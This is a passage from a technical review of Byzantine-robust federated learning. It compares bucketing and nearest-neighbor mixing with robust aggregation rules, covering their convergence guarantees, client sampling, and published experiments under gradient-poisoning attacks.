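$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\nabla L_H(\theta_{t-1})\|^2\le\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}+\frac{2M\,(L_H(\theta_0)-L^*)}{(1-\kappa B^2)\,T},$$

provided that $\kappa B^2<1$. If $\kappa B^2$ reaches 1, the permitted error can be as long as the gradient itself, and attackers may be able to cancel it.

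This can happen when the median is used alone. Consider a version of the regression example with a large, even number of honest clients, half with gradient $\theta$ and half with gradient 0, and one attacker that always sends 0. The median is then 0 at every model, so training never changes the model, even though the honest clients' average gradient is $\theta/2$.

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* derives the same condition with a more general argument. It treats the robust rule as a source of inexact gradients, with an absolute error governed by $\kappa G^2$ and a relative error governed by $\kappa B^2$, and applies existing results on gradient descent with such errors. For strongly convex losses, the remaining excess loss is at most $\kappa G^2/(\mu(1-\kappa B^2))$. This bound has the same order as the lower bound, even though the analysis uses nothing about the attackers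 except the size of the error they cause.

A rule with $\kappa=f/(n-2f)$ would satisfy $\kappa B^2<1$ all the way to the breakdown point. The proved coefficients fall well short of that. For a large number of clients, they guarantee convergence up to these corrupted fractions:

| Method | $B^2=1$ | $B^2=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 33% | 8.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 11% | 1.6% |
| Either median | none | none |
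| Either median, bucketing (on average) | 2.8% | 0.28% |
| Either median, mixing | 2.3% | 0.25% |
| Either median, mixing with clipping | 4.4% | 0.49% |
| Krum, mixing | 1.7% | 0.18% |

The bucketing row uses the best bucket size in each case, eight for $B^2=1$ and 80 for $B^2=10$. The trimmed mean's 11% is calculated with the coefficient from the original proof. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* lists a larger coefficient for this rule, $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{6f}{n-2f}\right)$, which would reduce the figure to about 8.5%, but the proof supports the smaller coefficient.

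Mixing gives training with a median a guarantee that the median alone lacks, but only when attackers make up no more than a few percent of the clients. A sharper analysis could raise the current limit of 2.3%, but not to one third. The true coefficient for mixing followed by the median is at least about $4f/(n-2f)$, so the condition $\kappa B^2<1$ fails for $B^2=1$ once attackers make up a sixth of the clients. Allouah and colleagues accordingly describe mixing as optimal in its error but not in its breakdown point.

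Attackers can also slow training. The number of rounds needed grows by a factor of $1/(1-\kappa B^2)$, which is about 1.5 for the trimmed mean with 5% attackers and $B^2=1$. It is an open question whether any robust method can avoid this slowdown.

In experiments, mixing tolerates far more attackers than the table guarantees. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each holding examples of only one digit, and one to nine attackers that flipped the sign of their gradients. Mixing followed by any of the four standard rules failed consistently only when attackers made up more than a quarter of all clients (four or more attackers). A quarter is the breakdown point for $B^2=2$, so growing heterogeneity could explain why training fails well before attackers make up half of the clients. The experiment does not establish this explanation,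 because the theorem applies to the hardest task with a given $B$, and the failure may instead come from the limits of mixing itself.

On the same digit task, they estimated that the error bound based on a single $G^2$ was vastly larger than the one based on $G$ and $B$, because a single $G^2$ has to cover the worst disagreement at any model, including models far from the optimum. For a regression task with 20 honest clients, the bound based on $G$ and $B$ followed the shape of the measured error as the number of attackers grew. But when attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients, the bound exceeded the loss of the untrained model, so it did not guarantee that training would help.

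### When honest clients share an optimum

The lower bound for training is proportional to $G^2$, so it vanishes if $G=0$. The assumption then becomes

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|\nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2\le B^2\,\|\nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2 .$$

At a joint optimum the right-hand side is zero, so every honest client's gradient must also be zero there. This means that one model suits all honest clients, which can happen when the model is overparameterized, with enough parameters to fit all of their data.

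The honest clients' updates still differ during training, but they get closer together as the model improves. The error that attackers can cause under any rule with a finite $\kappa$ therefore shrinks. In the regression example with ten honest clients at gradient $\theta$, ten at 0 and one attacker, the attacker can place its vector just inside the mixing cutoff and lower the median after mixing by about a fifth of the true average gradient $\theta/2$. The model still moves toward the shared optimum at $\theta=0$, at about 80% of the normal speed, and the attacker's influence shrinks along with $\theta$.

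Karimireddy and colleagues were the first to prove exact convergence in this setting. Their theorem requires

$$B^2<\frac{1}{60\,c\,\delta},$$

where $c$ is the constant of the robust aggregator, and it also covers noisy gradients. Its numerical condition is very strict. With bucketing and the geometric median, $c$ is at least 54, so for $B^2=1$ the theorem allows fewer than one attacker among 3,240 clients. For full gradients, setting $G=0$ in the bound based on $\kappa$ gives exact convergence under the milder condition $\kappa B^2<1$, so the percentages in the table above apply.

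Larger models may make these conditions easier to meet. When Karimireddy and colleagues widened a neural network for handwritten digits, the measured $B^2$ fell. In tests with 20 clients, three of them attackers, the wider networks also reached a lower training loss.

They also argue that the limit on $B^2$ is not a serious restriction, because one can always choose a smaller $B^2$ and compensate with a larger $G^2$ over the range of models that training visits. That keeps the convergence theorem applicable but gives up exact convergence, since any positive $G^2$ brings back an error term that does not vanish with more rounds.

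## What changes with noisy gradients, local training and client sampling?

The bounds in the last section assume that every client computes its gradient on all of its data and reports in every round. In practice, a client usually uses a small random batch, which gives a noisy (stochastic) gradient. It may also take several training steps before reporting, and the server may select it in only a few rounds.

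### Noise within clients, differences between them

Suppose each client's stochastic gradient equals its true gradient on average, with a mean squared error of at most $\sigma^2$. If clients draw their batches independently, the expected variance among honest clients' gradients in a round is at most $\sigma^2+G^2$.

Momentum reduces the noise term $\sigma^2$. Client $i$ keeps a running average of its own stochastic gradients $g_i^t$ and sends that instead:

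$$m_i^t=\beta\,m_i^{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_i^t .$$

Karimireddy and colleagues describe this as averaging over about $1/(1-\beta)$ gradients. If the model barely moves over those steps, the noise variance settles at $\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\sigma^2$, which is $\sigma^2/19$ for the common choice $\beta=0.9$. The heterogeneity remains because each client averages only gradients from its own data.

Suppose there are many honest clients, half with a true gradient of +1 and half with −1, and each gradient has added noise of variance 4. The variance across honest clients is then 5. Momentum with $\beta=0.9$ lowers it to 1.21, but no amount of momentum brings it below 1. Averaging the clients' momentum vectors in random buckets of two lowers it further, to about 0.61.

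Momentum can even make a plain median a worse estimate of the mean. If 55% of clients are at +1 and 45% at −1, the mean is 0.10. With normally distributed noise of variance 4, the two groups blur together, and the median over a very large number of clients is about 0.11. Momentum reduces the noise, which separates the groups and moves the median to about 0.39, so preprocessing has a larger error to correct.

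Servers still need something like momentum, because attackers can hide the same small shift in the noise every round. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky et al., 2023) cites an earlier proof that no method can guarantee arbitrarily high accuracy against attackers if it ignores which client sent which gradient. Momentum uses that information, since each client's average contains only that client's gradients.

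### Two convergence theorems with momentum

Write $\Delta=L_H(\theta_0)-L^*$ for the initial excess loss and $M$ for the smoothness constant, as before. For clients that send momentum and a $(\delta_{\max},c)$-robust aggregator, such as a median after bucketing, Theorem II of Karimireddy and colleagues gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L_H(\theta_{t-1})\|^2\le O\!\left(c\,\delta G^2+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{M\Delta}{T}\Big(c\,\delta+\frac1n\Big)}+\frac{M\Delta}{T}\right).$$

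Allouah and colleagues prove a counterpart for any $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, which covers mixing followed by a median. Their server returns the model $\hat\theta$ from a randomly chosen round. With their constants written out, Theorem 2 is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L_H(\hat\theta)\|^2\le 36\,\kappa G^2+72\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{M\Delta}{T}\Big(12\kappa+\frac{2}{n-f}\Big)}+\frac{216\,M\Delta}{T}$$

plus a noise term that shrinks like $T^{-3/2}$. The two bounds have the same form, with $\kappa$ in the role of $c\delta$. In both, the noise now disappears only like $1/\sqrt T$, and what remains in the end is proportional to $G^2$ alone.

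The theorem for mixing also sets momentum from the learning rate $\gamma$, using $\beta=\sqrt{1-24\gamma M}$. A smaller learning rate moves the model less per round, so old gradients stay relevant longer and clients can average over more of them. Without noise, this choice gives $\beta=0$, which is ordinary gradient descent. The earlier argument then bounds the average by $\kappa G^2$ plus a vanishing term, so the factor of 36 comes from the proof.

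Attackers also take away much of the benefit of having many clients. With no attackers, the bracket under the square root in the second theorem is $2/n$, or 0.02 for 100 clients. With five attackers and the best possible coefficient, $\kappa=f/(n-2f)$, it is 0.69. If convergence in practice roughly follows the bound, the server needs about 34 times as many rounds to reduce the noise term to the same size.

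Both theorems hold only on average. For mixing, the average is over the data batches and the choice of the final model. For bucketing, it is also over the server's shuffles, so Allouah and colleagues consider their guarantee for mixing strictly stronger. But the difference is smaller than with full gradients, because an unlucky run is now possible with either method. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether mixing with stochastic gradients has a guarantee for almost every run.

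### Several local steps

In standard federated learning a client takes $K$ training steps on its own data and sends the total change to its model. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, analyze this scheme with a robust rule in place of the average and call it FedRo. With small enough step sizes, the error that remains after many rounds is at most

$$165\,\kappa\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+6G^2\right).$$

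Local steps reduce noise much as momentum does. A client's total change is roughly the sum of $K$ stochastic gradients, so averaging it over the $K$ steps cuts the noise variance by a factor of $K$, while the heterogeneity remains. Local steps also let each client's model drift toward its own optimum. The theorem has separate terms for this drift, which grow with $K$ but vanish as the client's step size shrinks to zero. An earlier analysis by Data and Diggavi left an error that grew in proportion to $K$.

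In tests with 150 clients, raising $K$ from 5 to 35 improved accuracy against the stronger attacks. The client step size was proportional to $1/K$, which kept the total movement per round about the same. Clients did up to seven times as much computation to get the lower noise.

FedRo does not use momentum. If the server samples a small fraction of a large client population, a client may take part only once or twice in the whole run, so it has no recent gradients to average. The noise term $\kappa\sigma^2/K$ therefore does not vanish as the number of rounds grows, and the 2024 paper leaves open whether a method for this setting can remove it.

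### An unlucky draw of clients

Sampling also changes the number of attackers from round to round. One of the FedRo experiments has 150 clients, 15 of them attackers, and a server that draws 26 clients at random in each of 500 rounds. The number of attackers in a sample follows the hypergeometric distribution,

$$P(k\text{ attackers})=\binom{15}{k}\binom{135}{26-k}\Big/\binom{150}{26},$$

with a mean of 2.6. Setting $\hat f=3$, the number of attackers that the rule allows for, would match the average, but the sample exceeds it in a quarter of all rounds.

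| Attackers allowed for, $\hat f$ | Chance of more in one round | Chance of more at least once in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | nearly 100% |
| 6 | 0.53% | 93% |
| 7 | 0.08% | 34% |
| 8 | 0.009% | 4.6% |
| 9 | 0.0008% | 0.4% |

The server has to allow for nine attackers per round to be 99% sure that no round in the run has more. Allouah and colleagues use a general tail bound instead of the exact count and set $\hat f=11$. With 10% attackers in the population, the aggregation rule must therefore tolerate 35% or 42% attackers among the sampled clients.

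Client sampling makes the proved guarantee much weaker. The proved $\kappa$ of the trimmed mean rises from 0.84 when all 150 clients take part to 14 for 26 clients with $\hat f=9$, and to 62 with $\hat f=11$. For mixing followed by the trimmed mean, the combination in the paper's experiments, the corresponding values are 1.6, 65 and 369. With $\hat f=11$, each mixing neighborhood has only 15 members, although a typical sample contains 23 honest clients.

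Bucketing also suffers because a bucket size that looks safe for the whole population ($150/30=5$, so $s\le4$) is not safe for a sample. A median over the 26 updates fails only if at least 13 come from attackers, and the chance of that in 500 rounds is below one in a million. With buckets of two, the median can fail if seven of the 13 buckets contain an attacker's update. This happens in about 0.2% of rounds, after accounting for attackers that share a bucket. The chance that it happens at least once in the run is therefore 65%, and one such round is enough to ruin the model.

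Sampling more clients solves the problem, and the required sample size depends on the fraction of corrupted clients but hardly on the total number of clients. The 2024 paper gives a sample size beyond which $\hat f/\hat n$, where $\hat n$ is the number of sampled clients, stays within a constant factor of the true fraction. If a fifth of the clients are attackers, its formula gives 186 clients for 500 rounds at 99% confidence, whether the population is a thousand or a million. A second formula, for the smallest sample with any guarantee, gives 57. In an experiment with 30 attackers among 150 clients, mixing with the trimmed mean failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients, so the second formula requires about twice as many clients as this experiment needed.

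### Variance reduction and rounds with an attacker majority

Variance reduction is a different way to suppress batch noise. Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, combine it with bucketing in a method called Byz-VR-MARINA. In each round the server flips one coin for everybody. With a small probability $p$, every client computes its full gradient. Otherwise each client starts from the server's last aggregate $R_t$ and adds the change in its gradient between the last two models, both computed on the same small batch:

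$$g_i^{t+1}=R_t+\tilde g_i(\theta_t)-\tilde g_i(\theta_{t-1}).$$

When the model moves only a little, this change is small for every honest client, so honest updates lie close together in most rounds, even if the clients' data differ. An attacker then has little room to deviate without standing out. The full differences between clients return in the full-gradient rounds.

For a robust aggregator such as a median with bucketing, the expected squared gradient is at most a term that shrinks like $1/T$ plus

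$$\frac{24\,c\,\delta G^2}{p}.$$

The first term improves on the $1/\sqrt T$ of the momentum theorems, and the proof does not need a fixed bound $\sigma^2$ on the noise. The second term, which measures the effect of heterogeneity, is larger than the lower bound by a factor of order $1/p$. To limit the computation spent on full gradients, $p$ has to be about the batch size divided by the size of a client's dataset. If each batch is 1% of the dataset, the factor is on the order of 100, so the guarantee is most useful when clients hold similar data.

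In the main experiment, four honest clients and one attacker all had the same complete dataset, and the server used buckets of two and the coordinate-wise median. Byz-VR-MARINA approached the exact solution at a constant rate per round, while none of the methods without variance reduction did. Because the clients had identical data ($G=0$), this result concerns batch noise and does not show how well bucketing works when clients have different data.

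Malinovsky and colleagues extend the method to client sampling. They shorten every gradient change to at most a multiple of the distance the model has just moved, so even if all the clients sampled in a round are attackers, they can shift the server's estimate by only a limited amount. Bucketing plays a smaller part, letting Krum and the medians meet the theorem's requirements. The method converges even if the server samples one client in most rounds, but it still needs occasional rounds with full gradients and many more clients. Allouah and colleagues also object that its remaining error, like that of Byz-VR-MARINA, is too large by a factor of $1/p$.

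A simpler remedy, used in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025), is for the server to store each client's most recent momentum and apply the robust rule to the fresh vectors from sampled clients together with the stored vectors from the absent ones. The corrupted fraction of the rule's inputs then always equals that of the whole population, even when most of the sampled clients are attackers. In the example above, that is 10% in every round, instead of the 35% or more that the server must otherwise allow for. The server has to store one vector per client, and many of these are out of date if clients seldom take part.

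### Losses whose curvature grows with the gradient

All of these theorems assume one smoothness constant for the whole loss. The function $\|\theta\|^4$ has none, because its gradient changes faster and faster away from zero. A weaker condition, called $(L_0,L_1)$-smoothness, covers such cases by letting the constant grow with the gradient:

$$\|\nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L_i(\theta')\|\le\Big(L_0+L_1\sup_{u}\|\nabla L_i(u)\|\Big)\|\theta-\theta'\| ,$$

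where $u$ ranges over the line between the two models. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L0, L1)-Smoothness*, whose bound for mixing with plain distances came up earlier, study a method for these losses called Byz-NSGDM. Clients send momentum, the server mixes and aggregates it into a vector $R_t$, and the model takes a step of fixed length in that direction:

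$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\gamma\,\frac{R_t}{\|R_t\|}.$$

A very steep region, or a very long vector from an attacker, therefore cannot throw the model far off in one step. With $\gamma$ proportional to $T^{-3/4}$ and $1-\beta=(T+1)^{-1/2}$, the smallest expected gradient length over the run is at most

$$O(T^{-1/4})+4\kappa G .$$

This bounds the length rather than its square, so the rate matches the $1/\sqrt T$ of the other momentum theorems. The coefficient $\kappa$ is the one for plain distances, which mixing improves less. The paper's experiments have three attackers among 20 clients. For that setting, the proved value of $\kappa$ is 2.4 for the geometric median alone and at least 4.1 with mixing, so the theory gives no reason to mix.

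The experiments test the fixed step length. They do not settle the matter, because all the compared methods used mixing. On handwritten digits sorted by class, with sign-flipping attackers, Byz-NSGDM reached about 86% accuracy. Ordinary momentum reached 81.8% with a decaying learning rate and 76.5–78.8% with a constant one. Under two other attacks, the methods were about equal, at 88–96%. One of those attacks is called "mimic", although its attackers do not copy a client. After 50 rounds, they send the honest average reversed and doubled, which is inner-product manipulation.

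Bolatov and colleagues also trained a small GPT (about 0.4 million parameters) to predict text from Shakespeare's works, giving each client a different stretch of text. They measured perplexity, which is lower for better predictions and equals 65 for uniform guessing among the 65 characters. All methods reached about 10–12, and Byz-NSGDM was best or close to it in most cases. On the function $\|\theta\|^4$, its final gradient norm was about half that of the better competitor.

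These runs used a constant $\beta=0.9$ and a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, which the theorem does not cover. On the digit task, $\beta$ values from 0.9 to 0.99 consistently beat smaller ones, including no momentum.

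## Do these steps improve training under attack?

In experiments from the paper that introduced it, nearest-neighbor mixing raises accuracy under almost every attack. Bucketing repairs much of the damage that uneven data do to robust rules, but it can lower accuracy when attackers adjust their vectors to the server's rule.

### Bucketing with one or two digits per client

Karimireddy and colleagues trained a small neural network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They sorted the training images by digit and cut the sorted list into equal parts, one for each honest client, so most clients held images of only one or two digits. They ran each test three times and averaged the accuracy over the last 150 training steps.

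The paper's first test had no attackers but very unequal class sizes. Each digit had about half as many images as the next most common one, so the most common digit had about 500 times as many as the rarest. The paper's list of settings gives 24 clients for this test, although its main text gives 20. With 24 clients, about 12 hold only the most common digit, six hold only the second and three hold only the third, while the last three share the other seven digits. A median follows the large groups, so those last three clients have little effect on it. The test images were just as unbalanced, so a model that recognized only the three most common digits would still score about 87%.

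The second test had equal class sizes and 25 clients, five of which carried out the mimic attack. The attackers observed the honest updates for about one pass through the data to find the direction in which they varied most. They then copied the client whose update lay farthest along that direction.

| Rule | No attackers, alone | No attackers, buckets of two | Mimic, alone | Mimic, buckets of two |
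|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing helped Krum and both medians in both tests. The geometric median with bucketing came within two points of plain averaging, and its standard deviation between runs under the mimic attack fell from 9.3 points to 0.5. Krum still performed poorly under attack. It returns the average of a single bucket, so each training step uses data from only two clients and therefore only a few of the ten digits.

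When the clients held similar data, Krum and the medians reached at least 90% accuracy under the mimic attack without bucketing, and bucketing added at most 1.3 points. This supports the explanation that bucketing works by reducing the differences between honest clients.

However, no combination in the table clearly beats plain averaging, which has no defense against attacks. The mimic attack barely affects averaging, because it only gives one client's data six times the normal weight. In these two tests, therefore, bucketing makes up for a weakness of the robust rules.

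Karimireddy and colleagues also tested attacks that are more dangerous to an average. With 25 clients and five attackers, they ran bit flipping, label flipping, mimic, inner-product manipulation and "a little is enough". Bucketing improved almost every aggregation rule under every attack. Against the last two attacks, momentum alone was not enough, but combining it with bucketing worked well.

Those last two attacks were mild, though. For inner-product manipulation, the attackers sent the same shrunken vectors as in the test with 53 clients. For "a little is enough", they shifted their vectors by only about 0.25 standard deviations, a number calculated for a median of all 25 updates. Five attackers need eight honest values beyond their own to form a majority of 13, and in a normal distribution about eight of 20 honest values lie more than 0.25 standard deviations above the mean. Buckets of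 two halve this shift for most attackers, and the attackers did not enlarge it to compensate.

### Centered clipping

Centered clipping, the last rule in the table, limits how far each client can move the result. The server starts from a guess $v$ of the honest average, such as the previous round's output, and shortens every difference from $v$ that is longer than a chosen radius $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{CClip}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-v)\,\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|x_i-v\|}\right).$$

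Centered clipping returns the plain average if every update is within the radius $\tau$ of the guess $v$. For the nine honest clients at +1 and −1, it returns exactly 1/9 when $v=0$ and $\tau$ is at least 1. An attacker can contribute at most $\tau/n$ to the sum, however long its vector is. Karimireddy and colleagues cite an earlier proof that centered clipping satisfies their definition of a robust aggregator without bucketing when at most 10% of clients are attackers.

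The radius is hard to choose because the right value depends on how far apart the honest updates are. Karimireddy and colleagues used $\tau=10/(1-\beta)$, which is 10 without momentum and 100 with $\beta=0.9$. They scaled it this way because their software adds up past gradients without the factor $1-\beta$, which makes momentum vectors longer. With $\beta=0.99$, the scaled radius failed under label flipping.

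With a large radius, centered clipping behaves much like the plain average, which scored just as well in the table. Its high scores are therefore weak evidence that it can withstand harsher attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues still recommend it for practical use, and suggest the geometric median with bucketing and momentum when a good radius is hard to find. Their test with 53 clients, almost 25% of them attackers, also used centered clipping as the base rule, so it provides little evidence on how well bucketing protects a median when that many clients are corrupted.

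### Mixing and bucketing against tuned attacks

Allouah and colleagues compared both steps with each other and with the aggregation rules alone. In their main experiment, 17 clients, four of them attackers, trained a network of about 176,000 parameters on MNIST for 800 steps with momentum. They divided the images among clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, so many clients had images of only one or a few digits. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0% accuracy.

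They also strengthened two of the attacks, "a little is enough" ("Little" in the table) and inner-product manipulation ("Inner"). In each round, these attackers tried a range of strengths and chose the one that moved the server's output farthest from the honest average. The table gives the best test accuracy (%) reached during training, averaged over five runs.

| Rule | Little | Inner | Label flip | Sign flip | Mimic | Worst case |
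|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 10.3 | 12.8 | 51.2 | 86.8 | 10.2 |
| Krum, bucketing | 44.8 | 36.1 | 56.2 | 47.5 | 94.9 | 36.1 |
| Krum, mixing | 78.3 | 70.1 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 92.0 | 65.6 | 93.9 | 57.9 | 96.9 | 57.9 |
| Geometric median, bucketing | 39.8 | 44.7 | 96.2 | 91.3 | 97.7 | 39.8 |
| Geometric median, mixing | 81.3 | 75.3 | 94.2 | 86.3 | 97.2 | 75.3 |
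| Coordinate-wise median | 68.7 | 19.5 | 33.3 | 28.0 | 64.0 | 19.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median, bucketing | 55.9 | 42.8 | 70.2 | 51.0 | 94.4 | 42.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median, mixing | 80.5 | 75.2 | 93.4 | 85.1 | 97.4 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 76.2 | 70.0 | 36.9 | 27.5 | 89.8 | 27.5 |
| Trimmed mean, bucketing | 55.9 | 42.8 | 70.2 | 51.0 | 94.4 | 42.8 |
| Trimmed mean, mixing | 79.0 | 79.9 | 94.8 | 84.8 | 96.0 | 79.0 |

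Mixing gave every base rule its best worst-case result. For Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, it was also the best choice under each of the five attacks. The choice of base rule mattered much less after mixing. Worst-case results ranged from 70% to 79% with mixing, compared with 10% to 58% for the rules alone. The trimmed mean and the median have identical rows after bucketing because trimming leaves only the middle of nine values.

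The geometric median is the exception. With it, bucketing beat mixing under label flipping, sign flipping and mimic, but by at most five points, and the standard deviations under the two flipping attacks were about three to four points. Against "a little is enough", the geometric median reached 92.0% without preprocessing, about 11 points more than with mixing. This difference is imprecise because it comes from five runs with standard deviations of 4 and 9 points, but it suggests that mixing can hurt a rule that already works well against a particular attack.

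These improvements exceed what the theory predicts. With four attackers among 17 clients, the factor $8f/(n-f)$ in the theorem for mixing is about 2.5, so the theorem does not guarantee that mixing reduces the error. The worst-case bound gives no reason to mix before a trimmed mean, yet mixing raised that rule's worst-case result by more than 50 points.

### Why bucketing can lower accuracy

Bucketing did worse than the bare rule in six of the 20 comparisons in the table, and five of those six involved the two tuned attacks. This is probably because bucketing can leave a larger share of the inputs corrupted. Buckets of two turn 17 updates into nine averages, and in about two thirds of rounds the four attackers all land in different buckets and corrupt four of the nine. If they push those four averages above all the honest ones in some coordinate, the median is the highest of the five honest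 averages.

If the honest values in that coordinate are normally distributed, the highest of five pair averages is about 0.8 standard deviations of the individual updates above the mean. Without bucketing, the median of the 17 values is the ninth lowest of the 13 honest ones, which is only about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean. Bucketing therefore roughly doubles the error in these rounds, even though it halves the variance of the honest inputs.

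The balance is different when honest clients form separate groups, because the median without bucketing can then be far from the mean. This would fit the results under mimic and label flipping, where bucketing raised the coordinate-wise median's accuracy by 30 and 37 points.

Differences in attack strength probably explain much of the disagreement between the two original papers. Karimireddy and colleagues fixed it in advance, whereas Allouah and colleagues let the attackers adjust to the server's rule. Allouah and colleagues also let the attackers corrupt a larger share of the inputs (four of nine, compared with five of 13).

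The papers also measure accuracy differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Allouah and colleagues report the highest accuracy reached during a run, so a run that reaches 80% and then collapses still counts as 80%. A real server would need trustworthy test data to recognize and keep its best model. Karimireddy and colleagues use a stricter measure, the average accuracy over the last 150 steps. This difference cannot explain bucketing's poor results in Allouah and colleagues' paper, because their more lenient measure raises every method's score.

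Allouah and colleagues also limited the length of gradients during training, a common technique that they note may itself add some robustness. They did this for all methods, so it affects the absolute accuracies more than the ranking. They got similar results with full gradients and with three other base rules.

### Color images

Allouah and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10, a set of small color images, using 17 clients with two, three or four attackers and more evenly divided data. With two attackers using the tuned version of "a little is enough" and a Dirichlet parameter of 1, the coordinate-wise and geometric medians with bucketing both ended near 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing among ten classes. Krum with bucketing did better, but it was less accurate and varied more between runs than any rule with mixing. When the clients' data were still more similar (parameter 10), the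 bucketed coordinate-wise median stayed at 10%, and the bucketed geometric median barely reached 30%.

Label flipping was much less harmful. All methods trained successfully, though bucketing was slower. With the more similar data, every aggregation rule combined with nearest-neighbor mixing learned almost as fast as plain averaging did without attackers. The other three attacks gave results like those for label flipping.

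The measurements of the error in each round, described earlier, come from runs with parameter 1 under the two tuned attacks. The coefficient $\kappa$ bounds the square of this error, so measuring the error tests the mechanism more directly than measuring accuracy does. The measurements support the claim that bucketing performs worse here because it estimates the honest average less well.

However, in all the runs with two attackers, the server used buckets of four, which let the attackers corrupt up to 40% of the inputs. With buckets of two, the size that worked well for Karimireddy and colleagues, the attackers could have corrupted at most two of nine inputs, or 22%. These runs therefore show that large buckets can fail badly, but not how well buckets of two would have done.

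### Tests by other researchers

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026) tested bucketing more independently in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*. They proposed their own rule and used bucketing only as a competitor, so they had no particular stake in whether bucketing improves another rule. They simulated 200 clients, 10% to 40% of them attackers, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They did not test mixing.

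To make the data uneven, they formed ten groups of clients, one for each class, and sent each image to the group for its class with probability 0.6 or 0.9 and otherwise to a random other group. The attacks were label flipping, "a little is enough", reversed gradients, backdoors (training the model to give a chosen wrong answer when an input contains a certain pattern) and a "double" attack that combines reversed gradients with randomly altered models.

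In Parsa and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, buckets of two made almost no difference to the geometric median. Over the 40 combinations of attack, attacker share and data split, the average change in accuracy was less than 0.1 percentage points, and in 37 of them the change was less than 2.5 points in either direction. Karimireddy and colleagues had found a gain of 12 points under the mimic attack. Parsa and colleagues did not use that attack, and each of their clients held more varied data, so bucketing may have had less to correct.

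Bucketing had larger effects on Bulyan, a rule that uses Krum to select a set of updates and then keeps the values near the median in each coordinate. The table gives Bulyan's accuracy, in percent, on CIFAR-10 with the more uneven data.

| Attack | 20% attackers, alone | 20% attackers, bucketing | 40% attackers, alone | 40% attackers, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 61.8 | 58.3 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
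| Reversed gradients | 60.5 | 61.6 | 56.2 | 47.2 |
| Backdoor | 54.5 | 58.6 | 18.6 | 48.0 |
| Double | 62.1 | 64.1 | 59.0 | 53.6 |
| A little is enough | 41.0 | 51.5 | 10.0 | 11.7 |

At 20% attackers, bucketing helped under four of the five attacks. At 40%, results with bucketing were five to nine points worse under three attacks but 29 points better under the backdoor attack. Eighty attackers among 200 clients spoil about 64 of the 100 buckets on average, so they control a clear majority of the rule's inputs. Bucketing can help here only because the attackers do not exploit that majority, so the 29-point gain is not evidence of real protection.

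The same experiments cast doubt on centered clipping. On MNIST with the more uneven data, reversed gradients from just 10% of the clients reduced its accuracy to 10%, with or without bucketing, and the plain average also fell to 10%. Under label flipping, its accuracy was within two points of the plain average at every attacker share. A clipping radius too large for the task would explain both results, which suggests that the rule depends heavily on that choice.

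Another outside test, in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, used 20 clients. Bucketed rules failed with more than four attackers, but the experiment does not show whether bucketing is useful with four or fewer.

### Benchmarks and software

No independent benchmark appears to compare bucketing directly with mixing. The closest thing to a common test platform is *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for simulating attacks and defenses. It includes both steps, several ways of dividing data unevenly, and tuned versions of the "a little is enough" and inner-product manipulation attacks. It shares three authors with the original paper on mixing.

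González and colleagues argue that results are hard to compare because research groups have mostly used their own code, with different assumptions and measures. Their library records the best accuracy reached during training under each attack and reports the lowest of these values, as in the worst-case column above. Their published example has ten honest clients and uses the trimmed mean after clipping and mixing. With two attackers and very uneven data, this combination did well against the tuned "a little is enough" attack but worse against two others. They do not compare it with bucketing.

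*SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks on federated learning, includes bucketing among its defenses, but it summarizes defenses by their average performance across attacks, which can hide a serious weakness. In the MNIST experiment of Allouah and colleagues, the bucketed geometric median averages 74% over the five attacks but reaches only 40% under one of them. The lowest value is more informative for security because attackers can choose the attack that works best.

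Weak test designs are a wider problem in this field. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), a review of defenses against poisoning, calls the experimental setups used to test these defenses an "often-overlooked aspect" of the literature.

### Attacks aimed at the grouping step

Even the lowest accuracy over five attacks is a worst case only among those five. There appears to be no published attack designed specifically against bucketing or mixing, so the experiments cannot show how well either would work against an attacker who had studied its weak points.

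The tuned attacks of Allouah and colleagues come closest. In the earlier ten-client example, where the honest standard deviation is 1, attackers who search for the most harmful multiple of it would choose one just below 3, which is essentially the careful attack on mixing at 2.9. So in one dimension, attackers who tune this way already find the method's weak point.

However, a real update has many thousands of entries, and the search varies only the strength of the attack, while its direction follows a fixed rule. An attack aimed at mixing could also choose the direction, for example by mirroring honest clients with unusual data, as in the earlier example with 21 clients. It is an open question whether this would seriously damage training.

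Nor do the experiments on bucketing include attackers who can predict the server's shuffles.

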